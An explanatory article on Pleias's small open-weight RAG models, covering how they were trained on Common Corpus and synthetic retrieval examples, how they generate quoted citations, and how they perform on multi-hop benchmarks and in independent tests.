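# Pleias-RAG: small language models that answer from documents and quote their sources

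## What the models are and what they were trained on

Pleias-RAG-350M and Pleias-RAG-1B are small language models that take a question and a set of documents, write an answer from the documents, and attach quotations to the answer's statements. Pleias, a company in Paris, released both in April 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download and run them on their own machine. The models do only one task, retrieval-augmented generation, and Pleias designed them to do it on cheap hardware.

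A language model is a program that predicts text. It computes how probable each possible next piece of a text is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. These pieces, called tokens, can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. The model computes its predictions using a large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts little by little until the predictions fit the training text. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, and a small language model has at most a few billion. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at one time. The two Pleias-RAG models have a context window of 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words, which must hold the question, the documents and everything the model writes.

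A language model that answers without outside sources must rely on what is stored in its parameters. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the two Pleias-RAG models, calls this using the model as a "latent database" and cites earlier work in which memorization and recall improved with the number of parameters. Models small enough for a phone, which the report puts at 125 to 500 million parameters, are therefore more likely to hallucinate, meaning that they fluently state things that are false.

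Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way around the problem. A search step finds relevant passages, software places them in the context window, and the language model writes its answer from them. These numbered passages are called sources. A model with 350 million parameters is unlikely to have memorized the fee for a building permit in a particular town, but it may well be able to find the fee on a page from the town's website. RAG can still fail if the search returns the wrong passages or if a small model misreads a difficult one. Pleias warned that retrieval errors and challenging texts could still cause trouble for an earlier model of this kind.

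### Pleias, Common Corpus and the base models

Pleias describes itself as a French private AI laboratory that trains language models for document processing. According to the website AI World, Pierre-Carl Langlais, Ivan Yamshchikov and Anastasia Stasenko founded it in 2024, although the technical report dates the team's first RAG deployments to 2023. The company trains its models on open data, meaning text in the public domain or under licences that permit reuse.

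Its main stock of such text is Common Corpus, which Pleias assembled itself. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, count 1,998,647,168,282 tokens in it, or about two trillion. The material falls into six collections:

- government, legal and financial documents (more than 407 billion tokens)
- books and periodicals from heritage institutions
- scientific papers
- program code (283 billion tokens)
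- a few web sources such as Wikipedia and Stack Exchange
- the contents of the Wikidata database, rewritten as plain statements

Mozilla's *Announcing Common Corpus* reports that over 40 percent of the corpus is in languages other than English. The corpus overlaps little with the web crawls on which most developers rely. When the team compared it with the thousand largest domains in one such crawl, FineWeb, fewer than 2 percent of the pages overlapped. Many of the older books and periodicals were transcribed automatically from scans, which leaves errors, so Pleias wrote tools to detect and correct them. The remaining errors may have some benefit, since Langlais and colleagues list familiarity with badly digitized PDFs among the advantages of their base models for RAG, where such files are common.

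Common Corpus contains two trillion tokens, while the large model families of 2025 were trained on 14 to 36 trillion. Langlais and colleagues concede that Common Corpus on its own is enough only for small models.

In December 2024, Pleias' *They Said It Couldn't Be Done* introduced the first of these models, three base models with 350 million, 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters. Their Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. A base model has only gone through pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text, so it continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to follow requests. All three use a tokenizer that Pleias made for them, which splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536. According to the technical report, it needs fewer tokens per word than the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models in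 French, Italian, Spanish, German and Polish, so more of a document in those languages fits into a small context window.

Pleias trained the 350-million-parameter model on about one trillion tokens in just under two days, using 64 Nvidia H100 chips. Training the 1.2-billion-parameter model took five days on 192 H100s and used nearly five trillion tokens, according to its model card. But the card lists only one pass over a lightly filtered Common Corpus (1.6 trillion tokens) and two passes over a more strictly filtered version (1.09 trillion each), which add up to 3.8 trillion. The paper *Common Corpus* reports three passes over the stricter version, bringing the total to about 4.9 trillion, so the card probably omits one.

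Pleias released two models for RAG alongside the base models, Pleias-Pico with 353 million parameters and Pleias-Nano with 1.2 billion. Pleias' *Common Models* (2024) dates all five models 5 December. To make Pico and Nano, Pleias continued training the two smaller base models on 45 billion tokens of retrieval examples drawn from Common Corpus. Pico made one pass through this data. Pleias reports three passes for Nano, but also 43,000 training steps of roughly a million tokens each, which is about one pass. Both models could already assess the sources they received and answer with references and excerpts. Their main weakness was that they generally switched language when the sources were in a different language from the question.

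### The April 2025 release

Pleias-RAG-350M and Pleias-RAG-1B were built on the base models of December 2024, not on Pico and Nano. The larger model has 1.2 billion parameters, which its name rounds to 1B. In a collection dated 24 April, Pleias (2025) offers each model in standard form and as a GGUF file, a format for running models without a graphics chip. The licence is again Apache 2.0, as VentureBeat's *Ethically trained AI startup Pleias releases new small reasoning models* reported.

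Developers often quantize a model, storing each parameter with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory, but this can reduce accuracy. Pleias left the CPU version of the 1.2-billion-parameter model unquantized and so expects no loss in answer quality. In the company's internal tests, a complex answer, including its intermediate reasoning, took about 20 seconds on a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory or less. Pleias does not specify the processor or the length of the documents, both of which would considerably affect the time.

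Pleias's interest in cheap hardware stems from conditions in Europe. A co-founder told VentureBeat that "not long ago" Europe had less than 2 percent of all H100 chips, while data protection rules gave organizations strong reasons to keep their documents on their own machines. Pleias wanted to build models that these organizations could run themselves in place of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It later built another RAG model on a different base, *Baguettotron*, a 321-million-parameter model that the European Open Source AI Index dates to November 2025. This RAG model writes quoted references in the same style and runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer.

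### How Pleias built the retrieval training set

Common Corpus is full of laws, novels and scientific papers, but it has no ready-made examples of the task, in which a model receives a question and several excerpts and has to write an answer with references. The team supplied these examples through mid-training, the continued training of a base model on billions of tokens of specialized data, between general pre-training and any final tuning. Langlais and colleagues trace the term to OpenAI in mid-2024 and say it has no settled definition yet. Mid-training differs from ordinary fine-tuning mostly in scale. Training on billions of tokens of one task makes a model less flexible, so whoever prepares the data has to anticipate variations and odd cases.

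Each training example imitates one search, and Pleias builds it by starting from the answer. A program draws a random excerpt from Common Corpus. Excerpts are at most about 512 tokens long because Pleias had already cut its texts into segments of that length for an earlier filtering step. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters that the team had fine-tuned for this task, then writes a question that the excerpt could answer. Generating a synthetic question from a genuine text in this way is called back-translation, a technique borrowed from machine translation, where researchers take a genuine sentence in the target language and have a model produce the missing original.

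The question is then used to search a random pool of 100,000 excerpts, or 500,000 for Wikipedia, where the variety of languages is greater. The search uses BM25, a keyword method that ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The question and the retrieved excerpts, between one and ten in the finished set, make up the example. If the starting excerpt is a paragraph from a patent for a bicycle brake, Gemma might generate a question about how the brake transmits force to the wheel. BM25 would return that paragraph, because the question shares words with it, along with other texts that mention brakes or bicycles.

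The team wanted the data to reflect the different ways people search, so the queries include ordinary questions, longer "issues" like those people post in forums or send to user support, and loose strings of keywords. For each excerpt, the team gave the fine-tuned Gemma a query type and language, which let them fix the share of each in advance. Langlais and colleagues found this model much better suited to the work than frontier models, even leaving aside the cost of generating three million queries.

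The finished set holds 3,126,691 examples and 9,471,995,091 tokens, or about 3,000 tokens per example. An average example thus fills roughly three quarters of the 4,096-token window. Ten excerpts of the full 512 tokens would overflow it before the model had written a word, and the team set its limit of ten sources with the size of the window in mind. The examples come from four parts of Common Corpus:

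| Origin of the excerpts | Examples | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Administrative documents | 1,203,612 | 38% |
| Cultural heritage books | 739,672 | 24% |
| Scientific excerpts and abstracts | 692,794 | 22% |
| Web texts | 490,613 | 16% |

The administrative documents are mainly American and French. They include filings with the US securities regulator, patents, publications of the French state's legal and administrative information service, and pages that Pleias had collected from French public bodies. Wikipedia, YouTube transcripts and Stack Exchange make up much of the web portion. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anybody will ask such a model about a nineteenth-century monograph from the heritage portion. But these books have the greatest variety of languages in the corpus, which they think may have helped the models maintain their performance across the main European languages.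 They report no experiment with the books left out. They excluded digitized newspapers because of their poorer quality.

The team writes that too often only the starting excerpt and one or two others helped answer the question. The likely reason is that the search pools were small. The scientific collection has about 11 million articles, so a random pool of 100,000 excerpts can include text from fewer than one in a hundred of them, and will usually lack a second text on the same narrow subject. Larger pools were hard to search because BM25 was slow even on a national supercomputer, and the team had to split the searches into many parallel jobs to finish in reasonable time. They intend to search far more text for future models. The current data gave the models a lot of practice in finding the one relevant source among several poor ones, but probably much less in weighing several good sources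 that overlap or disagree, which is common when a search engine works well.

Keyword search produced raw examples that were nearly always answerable and mostly contained only one language each, so the team altered some of them to teach the models to refuse and to switch languages. A fine-tuned Gemma wrote the answers and the reasoning traces, the intermediate text before each answer.

### The training run

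The team trained both models on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, using four nodes with four H100 chips each, a quarter of the chips that the smaller base model had needed. The runs were short enough for the team to compare several versions of the synthetic data. Each model went through the full synthetic dataset a little less than twice. For the smaller model, this was less than 2 percent of the trillion tokens it had seen in pre-training, and less than half the amount of retrieval examples that Pico had received.

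The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters. For Pico, Pleias had found nothing better than the low rate at which pre-training ended, but this time a rate about ten times the final pre-training rate worked better.

The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the training text, was still falling for Pleias-RAG-350M after 16 billion tokens. In early experiments with less carefully made reasoning traces, it had levelled off after a few billion. Langlais and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the improved traces and some to the adjusted settings. They take the curve as a sign that the model had not reached saturation. The curve is weaker evidence about the quality of the answers, because a falling loss shows only that the model is getting better at predicting its training text, and from about 9.5 billion tokens onward the model was seeing the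 same examples for the second time.

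## How the models turn documents into a cited answer

Each of Pleias's training examples ends in an answer that contains quotations. The two models learned to generate quotations one token at a time, like the rest of their text. Other systems produce citations differently, and the method affects how far a reader can trust the quoted words.

### Three ways to cite

In post-hoc citation, the model writes an answer without references. A separate step then compares the answer with the sources and attaches those that match. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* that earlier methods of this kind relied heavily on overlapping words, which fails when the answer paraphrases its source. If a source gives an office's closing time as 4:30 PM and the answer has "half past four", a program that counts shared words may miss the match.

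Pleias rejected post-hoc citation, which matches an answer to its sources after the answer is written, after running RAG systems in regulated sectors. Langlais and colleagues found the automatic matching unreliable and tracing a synthesized answer back to the original documents laborious. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared post-hoc citation with citation during writing on four datasets, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model for nearly all methods. On ALCE, a set of open-ended questions, the advanced post-hoc method included 75 percent of the correct references, against 37 percent for the corresponding method that cites during writing. On FEVER, where the task is to check factual claims, citing during writing was more accurate (94 percent against 75, on a measure that combines precision and recall) but covered only 27 percent of the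 correct references, against 74 percent. These results suggest that post-hoc citation is a stronger option than Pleias's account implies, but they do not settle which method makes an answer easiest to verify, because they measure whether references point to the right document or sentence, not the wording of quotations.

In anchor citation, ordinary software splits each document into passages and labels them. The model writes only the label of the passage it cites, and the software inserts the stored text. In *LongCite* (2024), the labels are sentence numbers, and a citation is one number or a range. Earlier work used blocks of text as the unit of citation, and these blocks often cut sentences off.

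*Deterministic Quoting*, from the medical device design company Invetech, describes a version of anchor citation for healthcare. The software discards any quoted text that the model writes, keeps only the label, and inserts the stored passage that matches it. If no passage matches, the quotation is invalid. Inserting stored text keeps quotations exact, but the model can still choose the wrong passage. When Invetech tested the method on 60 questions, every displayed quotation was verbatim, but only 92 percent of the quoted material was relevant.

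Pleias chose generated citation, in which the model works from sources in its context window and writes the quotations itself as part of the answer, without a lookup step. Qian and colleagues think that producing citations during writing often makes answers more consistent with their sources. They also stress that it is demanding, because the model has to read several sources, compose a coherent answer and place the citations correctly in one pass.

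### Anthropic's citation feature

Pleias explains its choice partly by contrasting it with a feature that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched in January 2025. A developer submits documents along with a question, and Claude answers in blocks of text, with supporting passages attached to the statements drawn from the documents. Langlais and colleagues inferred that Anthropic cuts the documents into chunks in advance, that the model outputs chunk identifiers, and that software then inserts the text of those chunks. Their main clue was that Anthropic does not count the quoted text as generated text.

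Anthropic's descriptions largely confirm this. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) said that the service splits documents into sentences unless developers supply their own chunks. According to Anthropic's documentation from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model outputs citations in a standard format, and software extracts the cited text and its location from them. Anthropic's current documentation, *Citations*, describes the same process and guarantees that every citation points to a valid place in the documents.

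Langlais and colleagues also objected that the chunking was undocumented and that citations varied widely in length, some as long as a paragraph. They seem to have been wrong about the documentation, since Anthropic explained the sentence chunking at about the time their report appeared. But they were right about the length, because the model can join consecutive sentences into one citation of a paragraph or more. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, tried the feature on one of his own blog posts and got back a two-sentence citation of 243 characters. The second sentence contained all the figures in Claude's statement, while the first mainly expressed Willison's relief at a change in the field. Developers can get shorter citations by submitting smaller chunks, but the feature cannot cite less than one chunk.

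### What Pleias gains and gives up

A generated quotation can begin and end wherever the answer requires. Pleias trained its models to shorten long excerpts and mark the omissions with "(…)", so the reader sees only the words relevant to the statement. Langlais and colleagues also expect quotations to fit better into the answer when the model writes both together. Generating the quotations also gives developers more control over how the sources are displayed.

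Pleias-RAG's quotations aren't guaranteed to be exact, because the model generates every quoted word. It can change a figure, drop a "not" or join two passages without marking the gap. Developers can catch such errors by splitting each quotation at its omission marks and searching for the pieces in the source. Langlais and colleagues plan to use this kind of matching in future training, as a reward for accurate quotation. The April 2025 models learned to quote only by imitating examples. Another drawback is that quoting a 50-token passage uses 50 of the 4,096 tokens in the context window, while a label would use only a few.

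Neither anchor citation nor generated citation proves that the model used the passage it cites. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) found that whether Llama-3.1-8B cites depends largely on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the question and the document.

### One question from start to finish

Langlais and colleagues ran a small set of handmade test cases throughout development. In one, a user asks for the opening hours of the Pinewood County Tax Office and the model receives three numbered sources. Source 1 gives the office's address, source 2 lists the ways to pay property tax, and source 3 gives the opening hours. The team published only the input and the final answer for this case, but the steps in between follow a fixed format.

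The model first identifies the language of the question, which here is English. It always reasons in English and answers in the language of the question. In another published run, the question and sources are in Italian, and the model analyzes them in English and answers in Italian, although it gives the wrong artist.

The model next writes the query analysis, a short passage about what the user wants to know and what form the answer should take. It then writes the query report, which classifies the question in one word. The Pinewood question would almost certainly be "trivial", meaning that it needs only a short, direct answer. A trivial question can still involve more than one source. In one printed example, the model has to find out which village a road leads to and then look up that village's population. It picks out the relevant sources in the query analysis and goes straight from the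 "trivial" label to the answer.

For Pinewood, the answer is one sentence with the opening hours, followed by a reference in a syntax inspired by Wikipedia. The reference has an opening "ref" tag with the source number, here 3, then the quotation and a closing tag. The quotation matches the answer word for word because source 3 answers the question in a single sentence. Early versions of the models had trouble answering such simple questions concisely, so the team adjusted the training data. Pleias also provides a software library that turns the tags into numbered notes, lists the quotations below the answer and exports the whole run as structured data.

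A more complicated question takes a longer route. Suppose the user asks for a full explanation of how to pay a property tax bill in person, which would draw on all three sources. The query report would then probably be "answerable", and the model would continue with a source analysis, which identifies the most useful sources and ranks them. A source report follows, with a verdict on whether the sources together are sufficient. The model then writes a draft and finally the answer with its references. The two reports have four possible verdicts each:

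| Report | Verdict | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query report | Answerable | The question is clear and needs a fuller answer | Source analysis |
| Query report | Trivial | A short answer is enough | The answer, without the remaining steps |
| Query report | Reformulated | The wording is poor | A rewritten question |
| Query report | Unclear | The question is unusable as it stands | A refusal, or a guess at what the user meant |
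| Source report | Extensive | The sources cover the question in detail | A detailed answer |
| Source report | Basic | The sources contain enough for an answer | An answer |
| Source report | Incomplete | The sources may cover part of the question | Possibly a partial answer |
| Source report | Infeasible | The sources cannot answer the question | A refusal |

Some of these verdicts are most useful if the surrounding application acts on them. The models cannot run a search themselves, but an application could search again with a reformulated question. It could also stop a run when the query report is "unclear" and ask the user to rephrase. Without such an application, the model continues writing.

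### Nineteen recycled vocabulary entries

Pleias uses control tokens, single vocabulary entries that serve only as markers, to show the model where the question ends, where each source begins, and where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. Many developers reserve empty entries for such purposes before pre-training. Langlais and colleagues object that many of these entries are never used, and that untrained tokens increase the risk of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in its input.

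Pleias instead converted the last 19 entries of the tokenizer's vocabulary. The tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new entry. The last entries added are therefore among the least useful, and they had also appeared least often in the base models' training. The tokenizer no longer has single entries for the number 737, the English word "catching", the French word "magnifique" and the root of a Greek verb, among others, but it can still represent all of these by combining smaller pieces.

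The models learned the markers' new meanings quickly. After a handful of training steps, they began to recognize the structure, and the old meanings were essentially gone. Langlais and colleagues think this explains much of the sharp fall in the loss at the start of training. Developers can also use the markers to separate the reasoning from the answer and show the user only the answer.

### Where the reasoning traces came from

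The control tokens mark the steps, but the models also needed examples of what to write in each one. Pleias generated these reasoning traces with larger models. The team randomly selected 4,000 examples from the retrieval training set and had the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 write a query analysis, a source analysis and a draft for each. Gemma then used this material to write full answers with references. The team extracted every quotation, matched it with its source and produced a shortened version. For trivial questions, the team stopped the sequence after the query analysis and prompted Gemma for a short answer. No single prompt produced all of this well, and Langlais and colleagues describe the finished traces as a "collage" of texts generated under very different conditions.

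The team removed invented citations and formatting errors from the 4,000 examples, then used them to fine-tune the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. This smaller model wrote the traces and answers for the full set of three million examples. It was cheaper to run, and in the team's experience, fine-tuned base models of 8 to 12 billion parameters are easier to steer. Langlais and colleagues also cite research in which the strongest models were not the best teachers. They filtered the full set too, but do not report how many invented quotations remained. Any that did could teach a model to misquote, since it learns to quote by imitating the examples.

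The models reason in a fixed order of steps because Langlais and colleagues assume that a small model with a very formal task does better when its reasoning is tightly constrained. The reasoning traces often repeat and rephrase earlier content, and the researchers suspect that this "tunnel-like reasoning" helps small models focus. They base this idea on research into the inner workings of language models and on their own experiments. They report no comparison with a model trained on the same data without the steps, so it is unclear how much the steps contribute to answer quality.

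### Exercises for difficult inputs

The searches behind the training examples were too regular to prepare the models for real use, so the team altered many of them. One problem was that early models trained on a fixed number of sources could no longer handle fewer, and sometimes invented the missing ones. The team therefore dropped sources at random, leaving between one and ten per example. Langlais and colleagues say the finished models can accept up to twenty sources, twice the maximum used in training.

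The order of the sources was also too predictable. The excerpt Gemma had based the question on was often first in the search results, so a model could do well by focusing on source 1. In the Pinewood example, focusing on source 1 would lead it to the office's address. The team shuffled the sources in half of the examples but kept the original order in the rest, because a good search engine does tend to put the most relevant results first.

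Since most examples were in a single language, the team translated the question in 5 percent of them and one or more of the sources in another 5 percent, or roughly 156,000 examples each. The models therefore trained on many cases that required reading one language and answering in another, which Pico and Nano had handled poorly. Langlais and colleagues think this training is probably the main reason the new models can handle language switching.

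Nearly all the examples were also answerable, but the public will often ask about things the documents don't cover. The team therefore replaced the question in about 5 percent of the examples with a random one unrelated to the sources, so that the correct response was to refuse.

### Missing facts and the Carlsen example

The models sometimes fail to refuse when they should. Langlais and colleagues asked who Magnus Carlsen's wife is and supplied sources about the chess player's life that never mention her. The model gave general details of his life instead of saying that the sources do not contain the answer. The team acknowledges that the released models still tend to do this.

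The refusal exercise probably explains part of the problem. A randomly chosen question usually shares no names or subject with its sources, so the model can learn to refuse whenever the two look unrelated. But the sources about Carlsen match the question closely and lack only the fact the user wants. The format may also contribute, because a short question like this could easily get the "trivial" verdict. The model would then skip the source report, the only step in which it can label an answer "infeasible".

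*OCC-RAG* (Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues, 2026) later adopted Pleias's trace format for its own small models and made two changes that bear on this weakness. Its models must label every question, even a simple one, as answerable or unanswerable immediately before the final answer. To create refusal examples, the team removed some of the passages needed for an answer and checked whether a separate question-answering model could still find it. If that model failed, the example became a case for refusal, because the remaining sources were relevant to the question but no longer sufficient to answer it.

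## What the tests show and what a quotation proves

Pleias tested both models on three public benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. All three are in English and draw on Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata. Langlais and colleagues chose them because the questions are multi-hop, meaning no single source contains everything needed for the answer. One question in the HotpotQA benchmark asks for the 2011 population of the village at the far end of the A5117, an English road that starts in Shotwick. One source names the village, Helsby, and another gives its population. The other sources are distractors, which don't help answer the question.

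| Benchmark | Questions | Sources per question | Character | Grades counted as correct |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 12,557 | 10 | Simple comparisons, such as who was born first | "Yes" |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 10 | Questions like the one about the A5117 | "Yes" |
| MuSiQue | 4,185 | 20 | Convoluted questions that need several lookups | "Yes" and "rather yes" |

Pleias-RAG answers in full sentences with quotations, so the team could not grade its answers by checking for an exact match with the reference answers. Instead, they had Gemma 3 12B compare the two and grade each answer "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no". They counted "rather yes" as correct only on MuSiQue, where some answers would be hard even for a person to judge.

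A fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B had also written the answers used to train Pleias-RAG. If Gemma rates text that resembles its own more highly, the grading favoured Pleias. Giving the grader a reference answer reduces this risk, but Langlais and colleagues report no check against human graders. Other biases could have hurt Pleias. *Models for minimalist RAG* (Subramanian, Gungor and Elango, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rank answers and found that it tended to favour short ones, despite instructions to ignore length. It sometimes ranked an answer that named its source below an otherwise identical one that did not.

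### The rankings of April 2025

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, both Pleias models outperformed all the others tested. On HotpotQA, Langlais and colleagues describe them as comparable to the best models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. MuSiQue was harder, and only the Pleias and Qwen 2.5 models did well for their size. VentureBeat made a stronger claim than the technical report, writing that the Pleias models outperformed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on tasks including HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

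The other competitors were the Llama 3 series, SmolLM2 and Gemma 3 4B. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rankings are now mainly of historical interest. Pleias-RAG was also trained on three million examples of this one task, some of them made from Wikipedia, while the competitors were general-purpose models. The comparison is still fair for someone who only needs answers from documents.

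The tests may make the larger competitors look better at reading than they are. The team considers Wikipedia neutral because every developer trains on it, but larger models usually remember more of what they have read and may answer some questions from memory instead of from the sources.

### The translated test

To test the models in other languages, the team used Gemma 3 12B to translate HotpotQA into French, Italian, German and Spanish. They then divided each model's average score in those four languages by its English score. A model that answered 60 percent of questions correctly in English and an average of 54 percent in the other languages would keep 90 percent of its English performance, a loss of 10 percent.

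The Pleias models lost a negligible amount, and the 350-million-parameter model lost less than the larger one. The other models lost at least 10 percent, and those with fewer than a billion parameters lost up to 30 or 35 percent. The Pleias models had a slightly harder task, because they had to answer in the language of the question while the others could answer in English.

Pleias concludes in its model card that English test results for its models should largely carry over to the main European languages. One translated benchmark is weak evidence for this. The ratio measures how stable a score is across languages, so a model with a poor English score could keep all of it in the others. An average over four languages can also hide a low score in one of them. The test leaves out Polish, Portuguese and Latin, which the model card lists among the supported languages.

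The translations are literal, so the Beatles album *Help!* becomes *Aiuto!*. An Italian asking about a local tax would use administrative terms that hardly ever occur in translated English trivia. Gemma 3 12B, which made the translations, also generated the training questions, so the translated questions may resemble the Pleias models' training data more closely than real questions would. The sources are translated along with the questions, so the test does not measure how well the models answer an Italian question from French documents.

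### The 407 questions

Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both failed 864 questions, and Pleias-RAG-350M fully or partly solved 407 of them (47 percent). Pleias's model card for the 350M model indicates that these questions came from HotpotQA. If so, the 864 are about 12 percent of the benchmark. Langlais and colleagues conclude that the small model can supplement larger ones. A Pleias co-founder told VentureBeat that there was "a real complementarity" and attributed it to the reasoning pipeline.

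The two larger models score zero on these questions because the set includes only questions they both failed, so almost any third model would beat them there. To judge Pleias-RAG-350M, one also needs the number of questions that the larger models solved and it failed. If that number were 1,500, for example, anyone who replaced a larger model with the small one would lose far more correct answers than they gained. Langlais and colleagues do not give this number. They say they published every answer with its grade, which would allow others to calculate it, but Pleias's collection for the release lists only the models.

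The 407 include partly correct answers, which did not count in the main HotpotQA results. Even so, the result suggests that the small model fails on somewhat different questions. If the same questions were hard for every model, it would have solved few of the 864. An application could benefit from this only with a way to choose the right model for each question, which the team did not test.

### What the benchmarks left out

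The models treated every benchmark question as "trivial" and went straight from the query analysis to a short answer. The benchmarks therefore did not test the source analysis, source report or draft, or the longer answers these steps are meant to improve. Langlais and colleagues call this a significant discrepancy with common uses of RAG.

They also point out that the distractors often have nothing to do with the question. A working search engine returns passages on the right subject, which are harder to tell apart. Someone who asks for this year's property tax deadline may get last year's and a neighbouring county's along with the right one. A model that has only learned to discard unrelated passages may not choose correctly among these.

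The team's handmade test cases were closer to real use. They included questions the sources could not answer, questions and sources in different languages, and varying numbers of sources. But the team used these cases to adjust the training data and added new cases whenever it found a failure, such as the invented detour in the Carlsen example. It published no overall score for the handmade cases.

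The most important omission is a measure of the models' main selling point. Langlais and colleagues say the models ensure "systematic reference grounding for statements", but they report no score for the accuracy of citations or for refusals. Gemma compared only the final answer with the reference answer, so a correct answer with an invented quotation could get full marks. The team could have counted inexact quotations fairly easily, since it had already matched quotations with their sources when preparing the training data.

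### Exactness, support and correctness

A reader can check whether a quotation is exact, whether it supports the statement it accompanies, and whether that statement is correct. A quotation is exact if its words appear in the named source, apart from marked omissions, and ordinary software can test this. Judging whether the quotation gives good reason to believe the statement requires understanding both. A supported statement can still be wrong if the source is wrong.

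An answer can pass the first two checks and still be wrong. Savkin and colleagues gave several models a passage claiming that Charles de Gaulle was elected the first US president in 2022, then asked who the first US president was. A model that followed the passage would answer "Charles de Gaulle" and could support that answer with an exact quotation.

Langlais and colleagues print two complete runs of Pleias-RAG-350M as examples of questions that it solved and the two larger models did not. The two answers contain four quotations:

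| Statement in the answer | Is the quotation exact? | Does it support the statement? | Is the statement correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsby is connected to Shotwick and had a population of 5,117 in 2011 | No | Only the connection | Only the connection |
| Helsby had a population of 4,972 in 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lennon–McCartney first recorded "Act Naturally", which "If You've Got Trouble" replaced | Yes | No | No |
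| "Act Naturally" is a song written by Lennon–McCartney and recorded by the Beatles | Yes | No | Not about the writers |

The first inexact quotation reads "The A5117 runs between Shotwick and Helsby". The source describes the A5117 as a road in Cheshire, and its next sentence begins "It runs between Shotwick and Helsby". The model merged the two sentences without marking the omission. This error is harmless because the meaning is unchanged, but a search for the exact wording would find nothing.

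The false population is a more serious error. In its query analysis, the model misread the road number as a population and looked for a village with exactly 5,117 people. It still found Helsby and the right figure, but it gave both populations in the same sentence. The answer contradicts itself, although it includes 4,972, the benchmark's correct answer.

The Italian question asks who originally recorded the song that the Beatles chose over "If You've Got Trouble" for their film *Help!*. According to the sources, the song was "Act Naturally", originally recorded by Buck Owens with his band, the Buckaroos. In its query analysis, the model attributes the song to Lennon–McCartney and concludes that Ringo Starr was the original artist. Its answer then names Lennon–McCartney instead and reverses which song replaced which. Yet the last quotation in the answer says that the song was "originariamente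 registrata da Buck Owens e i Buckaroos" (originally recorded by Buck Owens and the Buckaroos). Software that checked only whether quotations matched the sources word for word would accept both quotations in this answer.

Langlais and colleagues nevertheless write that the model "manages to solve" this question. Gemma may have graded the answer as correct, perhaps because the right name appears in the quotation, or the team may have misjudged the example when selecting it. If Gemma made the mistake, the published scores probably include other wrong answers counted as right, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many.

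The quotation helps here, but only if the user reads it. A user who reads Italian and checks the last reference will see Buck Owens's name and notice the mistake, which would be much harder if the answer had no references.

### Independent results

Savkin and colleagues compared the larger Pleias model with general-purpose models and with their own OCC-RAG models. These are some of their results, as percentages:

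| Test | Pleias-RAG-1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3-1.7B, without thinking mode | OCC-RAG-1.7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA | 48.5 | 30.8 | 55.8 | 47.7 | 60.9 |
| MuSiQue | 15.0 | 12.8 | 30.1 | 20.1 | 38.2 |
| TAT-QA | 8.4 | 53.6 | 65.3 | 74.4 | 81.0 |
| ConFiQA | 37.3 | 62.1 | 69.8 | 64.8 | 81.4 |
| Memorization ratio (lower is better) | 25.3 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Refusal | 21.9 | 2.2 | 55.8 | 54.7 | 87.2 |

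HotpotQA is the most directly comparable to Pleias's own tests, because both teams used 7,405 questions with ten sources each. Pleias-RAG-1B did much better than Gemma 3 1B and about as well as the newer Qwen3-1.7B, although Qwen3-1.7B reached 60.9 percent when it could reason at length before answering. Pleias-RAG-1B was seven points behind Gemma 3 4B, one of the larger models Pleias had said it could compete with. These results partly confirm that Pleias-RAG-1B was strong for its size in April 2025.

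On MuSiQue, the Pleias model was only slightly ahead of Gemma 3 1B, even with ten sources per question instead of twenty. Savkin and colleagues suspect that it had too little training on multi-hop questions. This fits Pleias's training data, in which each question came from a single excerpt. But OCC-RAG had an advantage on this benchmark, because its team built some of its training questions from passages in MuSiQue's training set.

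Pleias-RAG's very low F1 score on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and text, probably reflects the scoring more than the model. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer and penalizes extra words. If the reference answer has two words and a 30-word answer includes both, precision is 2/30 and recall is 1, so F1 is only 12.5 percent. Pleias-RAG writes sentences with quotations, while OCC-RAG was trained on short answers.

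Answers to HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions counted as correct if they contained the reference answer anywhere, which can help a model that quotes its sources. Under this rule, the Italian answer about the Beatles would pass because "Buck Owens" appears in the quotation. Savkin and colleagues do not say whether they removed quotations before scoring.

ConFiQA tests whether models follow their sources or their memory by giving them sources with altered facts. The memorization ratio is the share of remembered answers among those that match either memory or the source. Pleias-RAG-1B had the highest ratio of the models tested, a poor result for a model designed to rely on sources. Its two ConFiQA scores imply that roughly 13 percent of its answers gave the remembered fact and about half gave neither fact, so interference from memory explains only part of its failure to follow the sources.

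For the refusal test, the researchers replaced each question's supporting passages and counted a refusal only if the answer contained the phrase "Not enough information". OCC-RAG was trained on that phrase, while Pleias-RAG refuses in its own words, so its score of 21.9 percent probably understates how often it refused. The size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, but a weakness in refusing would be consistent with the Carlsen example.

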